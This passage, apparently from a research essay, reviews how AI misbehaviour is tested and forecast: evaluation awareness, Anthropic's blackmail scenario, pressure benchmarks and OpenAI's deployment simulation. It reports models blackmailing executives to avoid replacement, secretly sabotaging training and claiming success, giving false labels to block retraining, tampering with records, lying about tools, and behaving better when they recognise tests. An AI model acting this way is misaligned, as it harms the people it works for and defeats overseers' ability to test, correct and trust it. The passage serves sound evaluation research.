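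Anthropic altered the model instead. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the company's researchers reduced the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that accompanied remarks about tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often in scenarios designed to tempt it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, discusses the experiment in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The researchers had identified features of the model's activity that became more prominent during alignment training, many of which concerned fake or fictional content. When they suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, remarks about tests fell sharply and misbehaviour rose, bringing the model closer to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 may therefore have come from recognising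 tests better.

This is probably the best evidence that awareness of being tested can make a leading model look safer than it is. It isn't conclusive, because suppressing a feature can have side effects. A model that is less alert to suspicious content may also be easier to lead into bad behavior, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions of this kind made one of their models return empty replies.

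Editing the written reasoning has had much smaller effects. In an experiment with eight open models and four sets of questions, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics, researchers inserted sentences about being tested a third of the way through the reasoning. The answers hardly changed. Removing such sentences when they occurred naturally also made little difference, and the models often wrote them again. Inserting a sentence at the very start had a larger effect, making non-committal answers to political questions 11 percentage points more common. The models may settle on an answer early and remark on the test later, in which case the remark does not cause the behaviour. But these models rarely behaved badly on the safety and alignment questions, so awareness could not have improved their conduct much. A parallel experiment on a single model also reached a different conclusion.

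A model can also behave differently in tests without mentioning that it is being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models deliberately trained to add more type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) in tests than in real use. They regenerated the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A gap between tests and real use remained, at 7% in one model and 65% in another. Because the researchers had trained these models to behave differently in tests, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models do so without mentioning the test.

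The effect seems uneven across ordinary models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning that they complied with requests at different rates depending on whether they thought their outputs were being observed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites other work in which models that had learned during training how tests are designed behaved more safely, even when they never mentioned a test. Such learning is hard to prevent, because researchers publish their tests and developers train models on text from the internet.

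### What good and bad behaviour in a test are worth

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, we learn little from seeing it pass. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, we think there is a 10% chance that a new model misbehaves in a fifth of the tempting situations it takes to be real, but never in those it recognises as tests. We think there is a 90% chance that it always behaves well. We run 50 tempting scenarios and see no misbehaviour.

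| Share of scenarios the model recognises | Chance that a two-faced model passes all 50 | Chance that the model is two-faced, after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 1 in 70,000 | practically zero |
| 90% | 36% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.1% |

With 90% recognition, a clean result is still some evidence, and running 250 scenarios would reduce the 3.9% to less than 0.1%. But this assumes that the model's chance of recognising a test is independent in each scenario. If all the scenarios share the same giveaway, the model will recognise nearly all of them or nearly none, and running more won't help. Varying the scenarios is therefore more useful than adding more of them. The AUROC scores above can't be used directly as the recognition rates in the first column, because they measure how well a model ranks transcripts when asked, not how often it spots a test unprompted.

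A more hopeful argument is that a model which behaves well whenever it might be observed will also behave well in use, as long as it can't be sure when nobody is watching. Drivers slow down for a camera box even if it may be empty. Some evidence suggests that models are unsure. When Li and colleagues showed six models real coding sessions and asked whether they were tests, the models said yes about half the time, though asking may have made that answer more likely. Developers can strengthen the argument by monitoring how people use their models.

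Newer models are better than older ones at telling tests from real use, and a long job in a real company contains more convincing detail than most testers can invent. A deceptive model also doesn't need to judge every situation correctly, because it could behave well whenever it was in doubt and misbehave only when it was nearly certain that nobody was watching. Good behaviour under uncertainty therefore offers some reassurance about everyday use, where a mistake does limited harm, but much less about rare occasions when the model has both a clear opportunity to misbehave and good evidence that the situation is real.

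Bad behaviour in an obvious test is ambiguous too, because the model may be playing along with a story. Xiong and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their models were more deceptive when the scenario was plainly artificial. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) likewise notes that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. In experiments reported in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, presenting a request as hypothetical turned refusals into compliance about twice as often as the reverse. Critics can reasonably argue that the models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's well-known scenario may also have been playing along.

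But role-play only partly excuses bad behaviour in tests. If models often mistake real sessions for tests, a model that misbehaves in what it takes for fiction may do the same with real accounts and files. To find out whether the behaviour would carry over into use, testers need to make the scenario more convincing and see how the behaviour changes. If it fades, role-play is the likelier explanation, but if it persists or grows, the developer has a problem to fix before release.

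## What do staged crises show about an AI system?

AI developers stage crises for their models much as the OSS did for its recruits. They invent a workplace, give the model a job and some tools, and arrange events so that it can succeed only by doing something harmful. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", the company's name for cases where an AI agent acts against the people it works for in order to protect itself or pursue a goal.

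### The blackmail scenario

*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, describes a study in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model access to the internal emails of a fictional company. The model learned from them that the company was about to replace it and that the person behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers designed the situation so that the model could either accept its replacement or use the affair to prevent it. They also made an executive's plans conflict with the goal in the model's instructions.

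Anthropic tested 16 models, including its own and others from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, the executive's life was in danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. Most of the models were willing to let him die. Anthropic called this version "extremely contrived".

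In a separate experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the simplest form of the role-play explanation, under which the model should blackmail more often when it thinks the scenario is fiction. But the researchers didn't assign runs to these groups. More careful reasoning might make the model both more likely to suspect a test and less likely to blackmail, so the gap doesn't prove that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail.

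### Why newer models pass

Newer Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in this test. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, the German technology site heise reports in *Anthropic finds answer*. A replication in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) covered the blackmail scenario and another in which the model could send company secrets to a competitor. Every model refused to send the secrets. The length limit cut off some replies in the blackmail scenario, but all of these were heading towards a refusal. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

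In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain how Anthropic reduced the rate. They attribute the original behaviour to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats where the model had no tools to use. On their account, when the model had tools and faced an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In support of this, they found that in a related scenario, where the model could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

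The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the test. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%. Conversations in which the model merely advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader automated assessment, which suggests that it had learned something more general.

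Only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were trained on near copies of the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike the training scenarios it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate was also partly due to recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the internal signs of that recognition, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

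A perfect score can therefore mean that the developer has changed the model's general tendency, or only that the model has learned how to behave in one famous story. Testers need scenarios that are new to the model to find out which is true.

### New scenarios for newer models

To find such scenarios, Lynch and colleagues imagined settings in which a misbehaving agent could do harm, had an automated auditor play everyone the agent dealt with, and read the transcripts for failures. When they found a striking failure, they ran the scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen leading models.

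One scenario made the model a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team planned to train a model in a way that the agent thought would stop that model from ever withdrawing its consent. The agent had objected, but the project lead had overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planted a file of zeros where the training job would load it instead of the real data, so the job ran normally but changed nothing. It then reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project lead questioned it directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs and openly interfered in 8 more. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 secretly sabotaged it once. The other ten models never did so in a combined 200 runs, though each sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

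In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup had paid himself $35,000 and wanted the agent to tidy the records before investors saw them. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Some failures involved acting against the founder instead. In one run, after he had told it to stop, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 warned the investors in a message from his laptop.

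The most careful of these experiments changed only one sentence of the prompt, so it supports a causal claim better than most staged crises do. Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts in which another AI had refused an order, and had to label each one "compliant" or "non-compliant". When the prompt said that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals away, the model gave the false label "compliant" in 74.4% of cases. When the prompt said that "compliant" labels would be used that way instead, it gave the false label in 3.3%. The transcripts and the right answers were the same under both prompts, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

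### Turning up the pressure

Testers can measure how much pressure matters by running the same task with and without it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 5,874 tasks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources. In each task, the agent has two tools for the job. The instructions forbid one of them and explain the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, so the agent must either keep failing or break the rule. Up to twelve messages from increasingly senior people then raise the pressure with news such as a closer deadline, heavier losses or the agent's likely replacement.

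Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of tasks without pressure and 46.9% with it. Rates under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's rate without pressure only partly predicted its rate under pressure. The published figures give a correlation of about .68 across the 12 models, with some large exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar rates without pressure, at 3.6% and 3.7%, but under pressure Sonnet 4 rose to 12.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 77.8%. Testing only without pressure would not have revealed this difference, which is probably the best argument for staging crises.

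The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% may overstate the effect of pressure, because agents under pressure also had more chances to misbehave. An agent had up to 12 turns at each level of pressure, so a full run could last 156 turns. Still, for some models, more than 90% of the forbidden acts came immediately after a pressure message, so the extra turns can't be the whole explanation.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder pressure that many real agents work under, an instruction to keep going until the job is done. In each of its 97 scenarios, set across seven fictional organisations, the agent can't finish the job without breaking a rule. For instance, it may have to pay out a grant that lacks a signature while everyone who could sign is away. In the high-pressure condition, the agent had instructions to finish the task, and software sent it back to work up to six times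 if it stopped.

When the rule was in an internal document, the 12 models broke it in 32.2% of runs without this pressure and 43.6% with it. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the rates were 4.7% and 8.5%. The agents seldom overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the document cases under pressure, it had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues also ran a control in which the software sent a bare notice without telling the agent to continue. The notice made almost no difference, so extra turns alone do not explain their result.

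*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a performance target that conflicts with a rule. In one of its 40 scenarios, the agent's target is to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit. One model called these results data entry errors and replaced all 25 with invented values. Each scenario has two versions, one that only mentions the target and one that requires the agent to meet it.

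| Test | Weaker pressure | Stronger pressure | Range across 12 models under stronger pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues: forbidden tool | 18.6% | 46.9% | 10.5% to 79.0% |
| Lee and colleagues: rule in a document | 32.2% | 43.6% | 1.0% to 89.7% |
| Li and colleagues: target against a rule | 29% | 33% | 0% to 69.2% |

In all three tests, the differences between models were far larger than the average effect of stronger pressure. Without pressure, six of the 12 models tested by Lee and colleagues broke the document rules in at least half of their runs, while the other six did so in no more than 6.2%.

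### From one scenario to the next

Small changes to a scenario often change how a model behaves, which suggests that these tests don't measure a steady tendency. In two of Li and colleagues' scenarios, the agent has to check experimental data against a statistical threshold and write a report. The models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal, mostly by manipulating the data, but in only 4.5% when it was for the renewal of a research grant. Li and colleagues suggest that the models responded to the different institutional setting, but comparing two scenarios can't establish which detail mattered.

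Sehwag and colleagues changed only the forbidden tool's name, so that it sounded harmless instead of harmful. The tool did the same thing and the instructions carried the same warning, yet the average rate at which models used it under pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the safest models in the test when the names sounded harmful, went from 15.8% to 59.3%.

Models can also rank very differently from one scenario to another. Twelve models went through both the research scenario and the startup scenario of Lynch and colleagues. Their rates of unauthorised interference with the research correlated at about −.14 with their rates of tampering with the founder's records. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.66 to .47, but there is no evidence in the data of a common trait of "misalignment" behind both behaviours. This makes sense, because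 an agent fails in the research scenario by defying the people in charge and in the startup scenario by obeying them. Assessors of people had a similar problem when ratings of one quality hardly agreed across exercises.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest test of whether anything predicts how a model's behaviour varies between situations. They split each of nine behavioural evaluations, including PropensityBench and the agentic misalignment scenarios, into many conditions. For each of 12 models (counting three of them twice, with and without reasoning), they measured how often the tested behaviour occurred in each condition. They then compared several ways of predicting which conditions would produce the behaviour most often, including asking the model how it would behave and observing it in newly written scenarios of the same kind.

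| Basis of the prediction | Average r, nine evaluations | r, agentic misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own account, given a description of the situation | .04 | .19 |
| The model's own forecast, given the exact test items | .24 | .18 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | .28 | .27 |
| The model's behaviour in similar scenarios | .14 | .56 |
| Other models' average behaviour in the same conditions | .53 | .30 |

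Models' predictions of their own behaviour were almost useless. Even when models had seen the exact test items, their answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general. They were also biased in their own favour, estimating their rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below a typical agent's. Sehwag and colleagues had found a similar gap between what models said and what they did. In more than 99% of cases, models answered that the rules did not allow the forbidden tool, but many of them then used it.

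Watching a model in similar scenarios predicted its behaviour hardly better on average, with a correlation of .14. For agentic misalignment, the correlation was .56, the best result of any method. Staged crises may therefore predict other staged crises of the same kind reasonably well. But agentic misalignment was only one of the nine evaluations, and Blandfort and Pawar excluded models whose behaviour varied too little between conditions to give a meaningful correlation. Some leading models almost never misbehaved in the agentic evaluations, so the result may not apply to them.

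Often the most useful information was how other models had behaved in the same conditions. Much of what a test picks up evidently comes from the situation, which pushes most models in the same direction. Other models' behaviour was most informative for reward hacking, where a model games the way its work is scored (.89). It was not informative for one of the tests of whether agents follow company policy (−.09), where each model had its own pattern. Testers can therefore learn a good deal from older or rival models about which situations are dangerous, at least for some kinds of misbehaviour.

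### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Critics object first that the tests give the model too few options. Anthropic conceded this about its 2025 study, which imposed "binary choices between failure and harm". It said that a model doing real work would usually have more options, and might raise its concerns or find another way. In PropensityBench, the permitted tool never works, and in Unfinished-Bench, the agent has nobody to ask. These designs produce plenty of misbehaviour to study, but they remove the responses a sensible employee would try.

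Another complaint is that testers search until something bad appears. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing something alarming in any scenario, purely by chance. A team that tries 200 scenarios has an 87% chance of finding at least one alarming transcript. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their search to find failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody searched for the scenarios in which it fails. Their repeated runs answer part of the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed secret sabotage in 11 of 20 runs, too often to be a fluke, although the team had selected that scenario because it produced failures in that model.

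*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers who had raised chimpanzees wrote down the animals' most impressive signs, such as "water bird" for a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes and lack of control conditions in studies of scheming. They also note that some of these studies told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs", which makes it hard to tell whether a harmful act came from the model or from the tester's instructions.

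This was a fair criticism of much of the work up to mid-2025, but later researchers have answered a good part of it by relying on more than an impressive transcript. Lee and colleagues ran matched pairs of tasks and a version without any rule, and used software to check whether the protected item had changed. Lynch and colleagues reversed the consequence of a label and found that the behaviour reversed too.

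The lack of real consequences is a harder problem. Nobody lost a job or a life in any of these tests, and if Kutasov and colleagues are right, the Claude 4 models were continuing a story. The same behavior could still do harm in real use, because a model may also mistake a real session for a story.

One main reply from defenders of the tests is that a test doesn't need a representative sample to show that a behavior is possible. If a developer claims that its model will never blackmail anyone, a single unprompted case refutes the claim, however odd the circumstances. Such a case can also expose a wider problem. The blackmail scenario led Anthropic to find that its safety training had almost entirely left out tool use, a gap that affected far more than blackmail.

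The other reply is that agents have begun to meet such conflicts in real work. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. Lee and colleagues cite an OpenAI report from August 2026 on agents that the company had trained to be persistent. These agents rarely gave up, and they increasingly turned to forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve. Such incidents show that these conflicts also arise outside the laboratory, but they don't confirm the rates in any particular test, since nobody knows how many agents faced a similar conflict and behaved well.

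### What a result can support

One run is enough to show that an act is possible if the instructions did not call for the act and the model had the information to see that it was wrong. A run without violations can't rule the act out. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios, but by their calculation it could still fail in up to 8.8% of such scenarios.

To show that one model is more prone to an act than another, testers need the same scenario, enough runs of each model, and a search that did not favour either. Twenty runs can reveal only large differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed secret sabotage in 11 of 20 runs, which suggests a true rate between 34% and 74%, while a model with none in 20 could still have a rate of up to 16%. Those ranges don't overlap, so the difference is real for that scenario. A gap of 7 against 5 could easily be chance. Since renaming a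 tool or changing the purpose of a report can move rates by 40 points or more, a ranking from one scenario applies only to that scenario until somebody repeats the comparison in others. Li and colleagues offer their benchmark for comparing models on the same set of scenarios, and say that it can't estimate how often incidents will happen in use.

To estimate how often the act will occur in use, testers also need to know how often the provoking situation arises:

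expected incidents = sessions × share of sessions with such a crisis × chance of the act in that crisis

Suppose a model commits blackmail in 96% of runs of a staged test and is then used in 100 million sessions. If one session in ten million resembles the test scenario, we should expect about 10 cases of blackmail. If one in ten thousand does, we should expect about 9,600. The test provides only the 96% figure, which might change if the scenario were worded differently. We can learn how often similar situations arise only from records of how people use the model.

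## Can a developer forecast how often a released model will misbehave?

Williams and colleagues replayed OpenAI's records of how people use its models, substituting models the company had not yet released. They call this method deployment simulation. Their study is the closest AI counterpart to the follow-ups of OSS recruits and AT&T managers, because they committed to a forecast and then compared it with what happened.

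### Five steps

The researchers pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation only up to that message. The unreleased model then writes a reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any important ones. They then finalise the instructions that a grader will use to recognise each kind, and use the share of replies it flags as their forecast. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies for hateful content, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

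Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as extremism or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely telling the user that work is going on in the background.

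A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the simulated and the real replies. This makes the two rates comparable, but the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the grader makes on both sets, so a forecast can match the measured rate while both are wrong. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 replies contain some misbehaviour, and that the grader flags all of them but also flags one in 10,000 of the replies that contain none. Half of its flags are then false. The OSS had a similar problem when it sent its own assessors overseas to find out how its recruits had done.

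### What the researchers committed themselves to

The team preregistered its test on GPT-5.4, publishing its hypotheses and methods before looking at the outcomes. The first hypothesis was that simulation would forecast rates of misbehaviour better than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The second was that simulation would also forecast them better than OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

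The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the revision. After looking, the team found and corrected two errors in its figures. The table gives p for each version, the chance of a result at least this favourable if simulation had no real advantage.

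| Simulation compared with | March forecasts | April forecasts | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's rates | .64 | .20 | .66 |
| Difficult prompts | .13 | .006 | .047 |

In one of the errors, the team miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were. With the right number, simulation went from slightly better than the old rates on average to slightly worse. The p-value for the corrected comparison with the difficult prompts is still below the usual threshold of .05, but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

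The March column matters most for deciding whether to release a model, because the April forecasts were not available before the release. Neither result in that column is statistically significant. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered but does not mention that the team revised them after the release.

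### Better or worse than the last model

Simulation did best at forecasting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right in 92% of the cases where both methods produced a forecast, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories, including those without difficult prompts, simulation was right in 84% of cases.

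Simulation's 92% and the prompts' 54% are 12 and 7 of the same 13 cases, and only four of those cases concern GPT-5.4. The researchers worked out the other nine retrospectively, for models already in use. Three of the prompts' six misses came from extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the score could not change. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the prompts in 7. The prompts still failed on extremism, because GPT-5.4 produced extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 real replies, up from 0.8 for GPT-5.2, while its score on the extremism prompts stayed perfect.

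When small changes count as well, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

### The forecast "same rate as last time"

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. It says the largest errors are roughly ten times bigger. Selected GPT-5.4 results show the range, in flagged replies per 100,000.

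| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming that unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The forecast was badly wrong for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had looked something up. The simulation predicted a rate about a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

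To compare forecasts over all 20 categories, Williams and colleagues used a standard score for predicted probabilities:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N the number of real replies and K the number flagged. The loss is small when K is unsurprising given p. The same proportional error adds about a hundred times as much to the loss when a behaviour is a hundred times as common, so a few common behaviours largely determine the average loss.

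Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly higher loss on average. Without the fabricated facts category, simulation would have had the lower average too. So the p-value of .66 doesn't establish that simulation is no better than the old rates, but an elaborate method still failed to beat a forecast that takes no extra work.

Simulation was closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI argues that the categories with large changes are the important ones. It is reasonable for a developer to care most about those, but comparing the methods only on them favors simulation, because the old rate is guaranteed to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each one. The developer also doesn't know before a release which categories those will be.

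### Why .91 is not better than .37

Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of .91, calculated on logarithms so that a doubling counts the same for rare and common behaviours. This figure isn't comparable to the .37 for assessment centres, which describes how well a centre ranks people on one outcome.

The .91 mostly reflects how much more common some misbehaviours are than others. An employer who had never met its staff could get a similar figure by forecasting that they will arrive late more often than they steal, and steal more often than they start fires.

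An invented example shows how little such a correlation demands. The figures are again rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Old model | Forecast for new model | New model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| D | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

The forecaster gets every direction of change wrong and misses every rate by a factor of four. The correlation, again using logarithms, is .89.

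The same effect appears in OpenAI's own data. Across the 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, the published rates in simulation and in real use have a correlation of about .88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast instead gives .87. Almost all of the correlation therefore comes from knowing which misbehaviours are common, which OpenAI already knew before running the simulation.

A harder test is whether the forecast changes from GPT-5.2's rates match the real changes. The two correlate at about .39, or .73 without calculator hacking. With so few categories, the .39 could plausibly be anywhere from about −.06 to .71. It is also somewhat inflated, because both changes are measured from the same GPT-5.2 rates and share any errors in them. The .39 is close to .37 only by coincidence.

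The fairest way to compare simulation with assessment centres is by how often each picks the better of two models or two people. Assessment-centre scores correlate with job performance at r = .37, which means the higher scorer of two candidates has a 62% chance of doing better at work. Simulation picks the better of two models when it forecasts whether a behaviour will become more or less common. It was right in 20 of 27 cases, or 74%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 87%. Simulation may therefore rank models better than assessment centres rank people, but because that range includes 62%, nobody can yet say so with confidence.

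### Test environment and changed traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations. Any difference between the misbehavior rates in this simulation and those seen in use must come from the test environment. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies in its own, which isolates the effect of the different conversations.

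The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, the calculator-hacking failure was an engineering fault and not a limit of the method. But the two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled, so removing one can make an individual forecast worse.

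The rate of misbehaviour also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. In a typical category, it varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, though the largest shifts came with new models. OpenAI changes a model's standing instructions after release, which may explain part of the week-to-week variation. The researchers concluded that they should have used the most recent conversations instead of conversations from the whole release.

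### Misbehaviour that was not on the list

Deployment simulation uses an auditor to look for kinds of misbehaviour not already on the list, whereas wartime assessors could rate only the qualities they had thought of. The team's third hypothesis was that the auditor had missed no kind of misbehaviour, and an audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind. This conclusion rests on the assumption that the auditor never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

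One case suggests that the auditor can find new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the auditor identified it when Williams and colleagues later simulated that release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. OpenAI does not expect the method to work for behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Whether the model noticed

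Real conversations should look less like a test than invented ones. To check this, Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from several conventional tests, simulated continuations of its past conversations, and real conversations. A second copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from a test.

It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each conventional test as tests. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Many of those real conversations involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The giveaways in the conventional tests were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py".

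The model's written reasoning supported the same conclusion. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 stated that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in 62% to 76% of the test samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations.

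This is strong evidence that replayed conversations look natural, but GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in those conversations itself. In an actual forecast, a new model takes over from an older one halfway through, and the switch might look odd. Later figures give some cause for concern. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, says that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks. The rate was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

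OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the forecast's validity depends on how well Astra can tell them apart, which this check doesn't measure. The 9.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how often Astra suspects a test in real work. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that tool errors and unexpected file changes seem to make models suspect a test in real use too.

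### Simulating the tools

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one job, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would risk the damage the test is supposed to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of past tool calls and their results, and some read-only network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated continuations of the same session and had to say which was real. When the simulating model had none of these resources, the judge chose the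 simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When the model had all of them, the judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing.

The team had tuned the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. A result near 50% means only that this judge could not tell the difference. In OpenAI's later reports, the figure fell to about 42% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

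### Forecasts from public conversations

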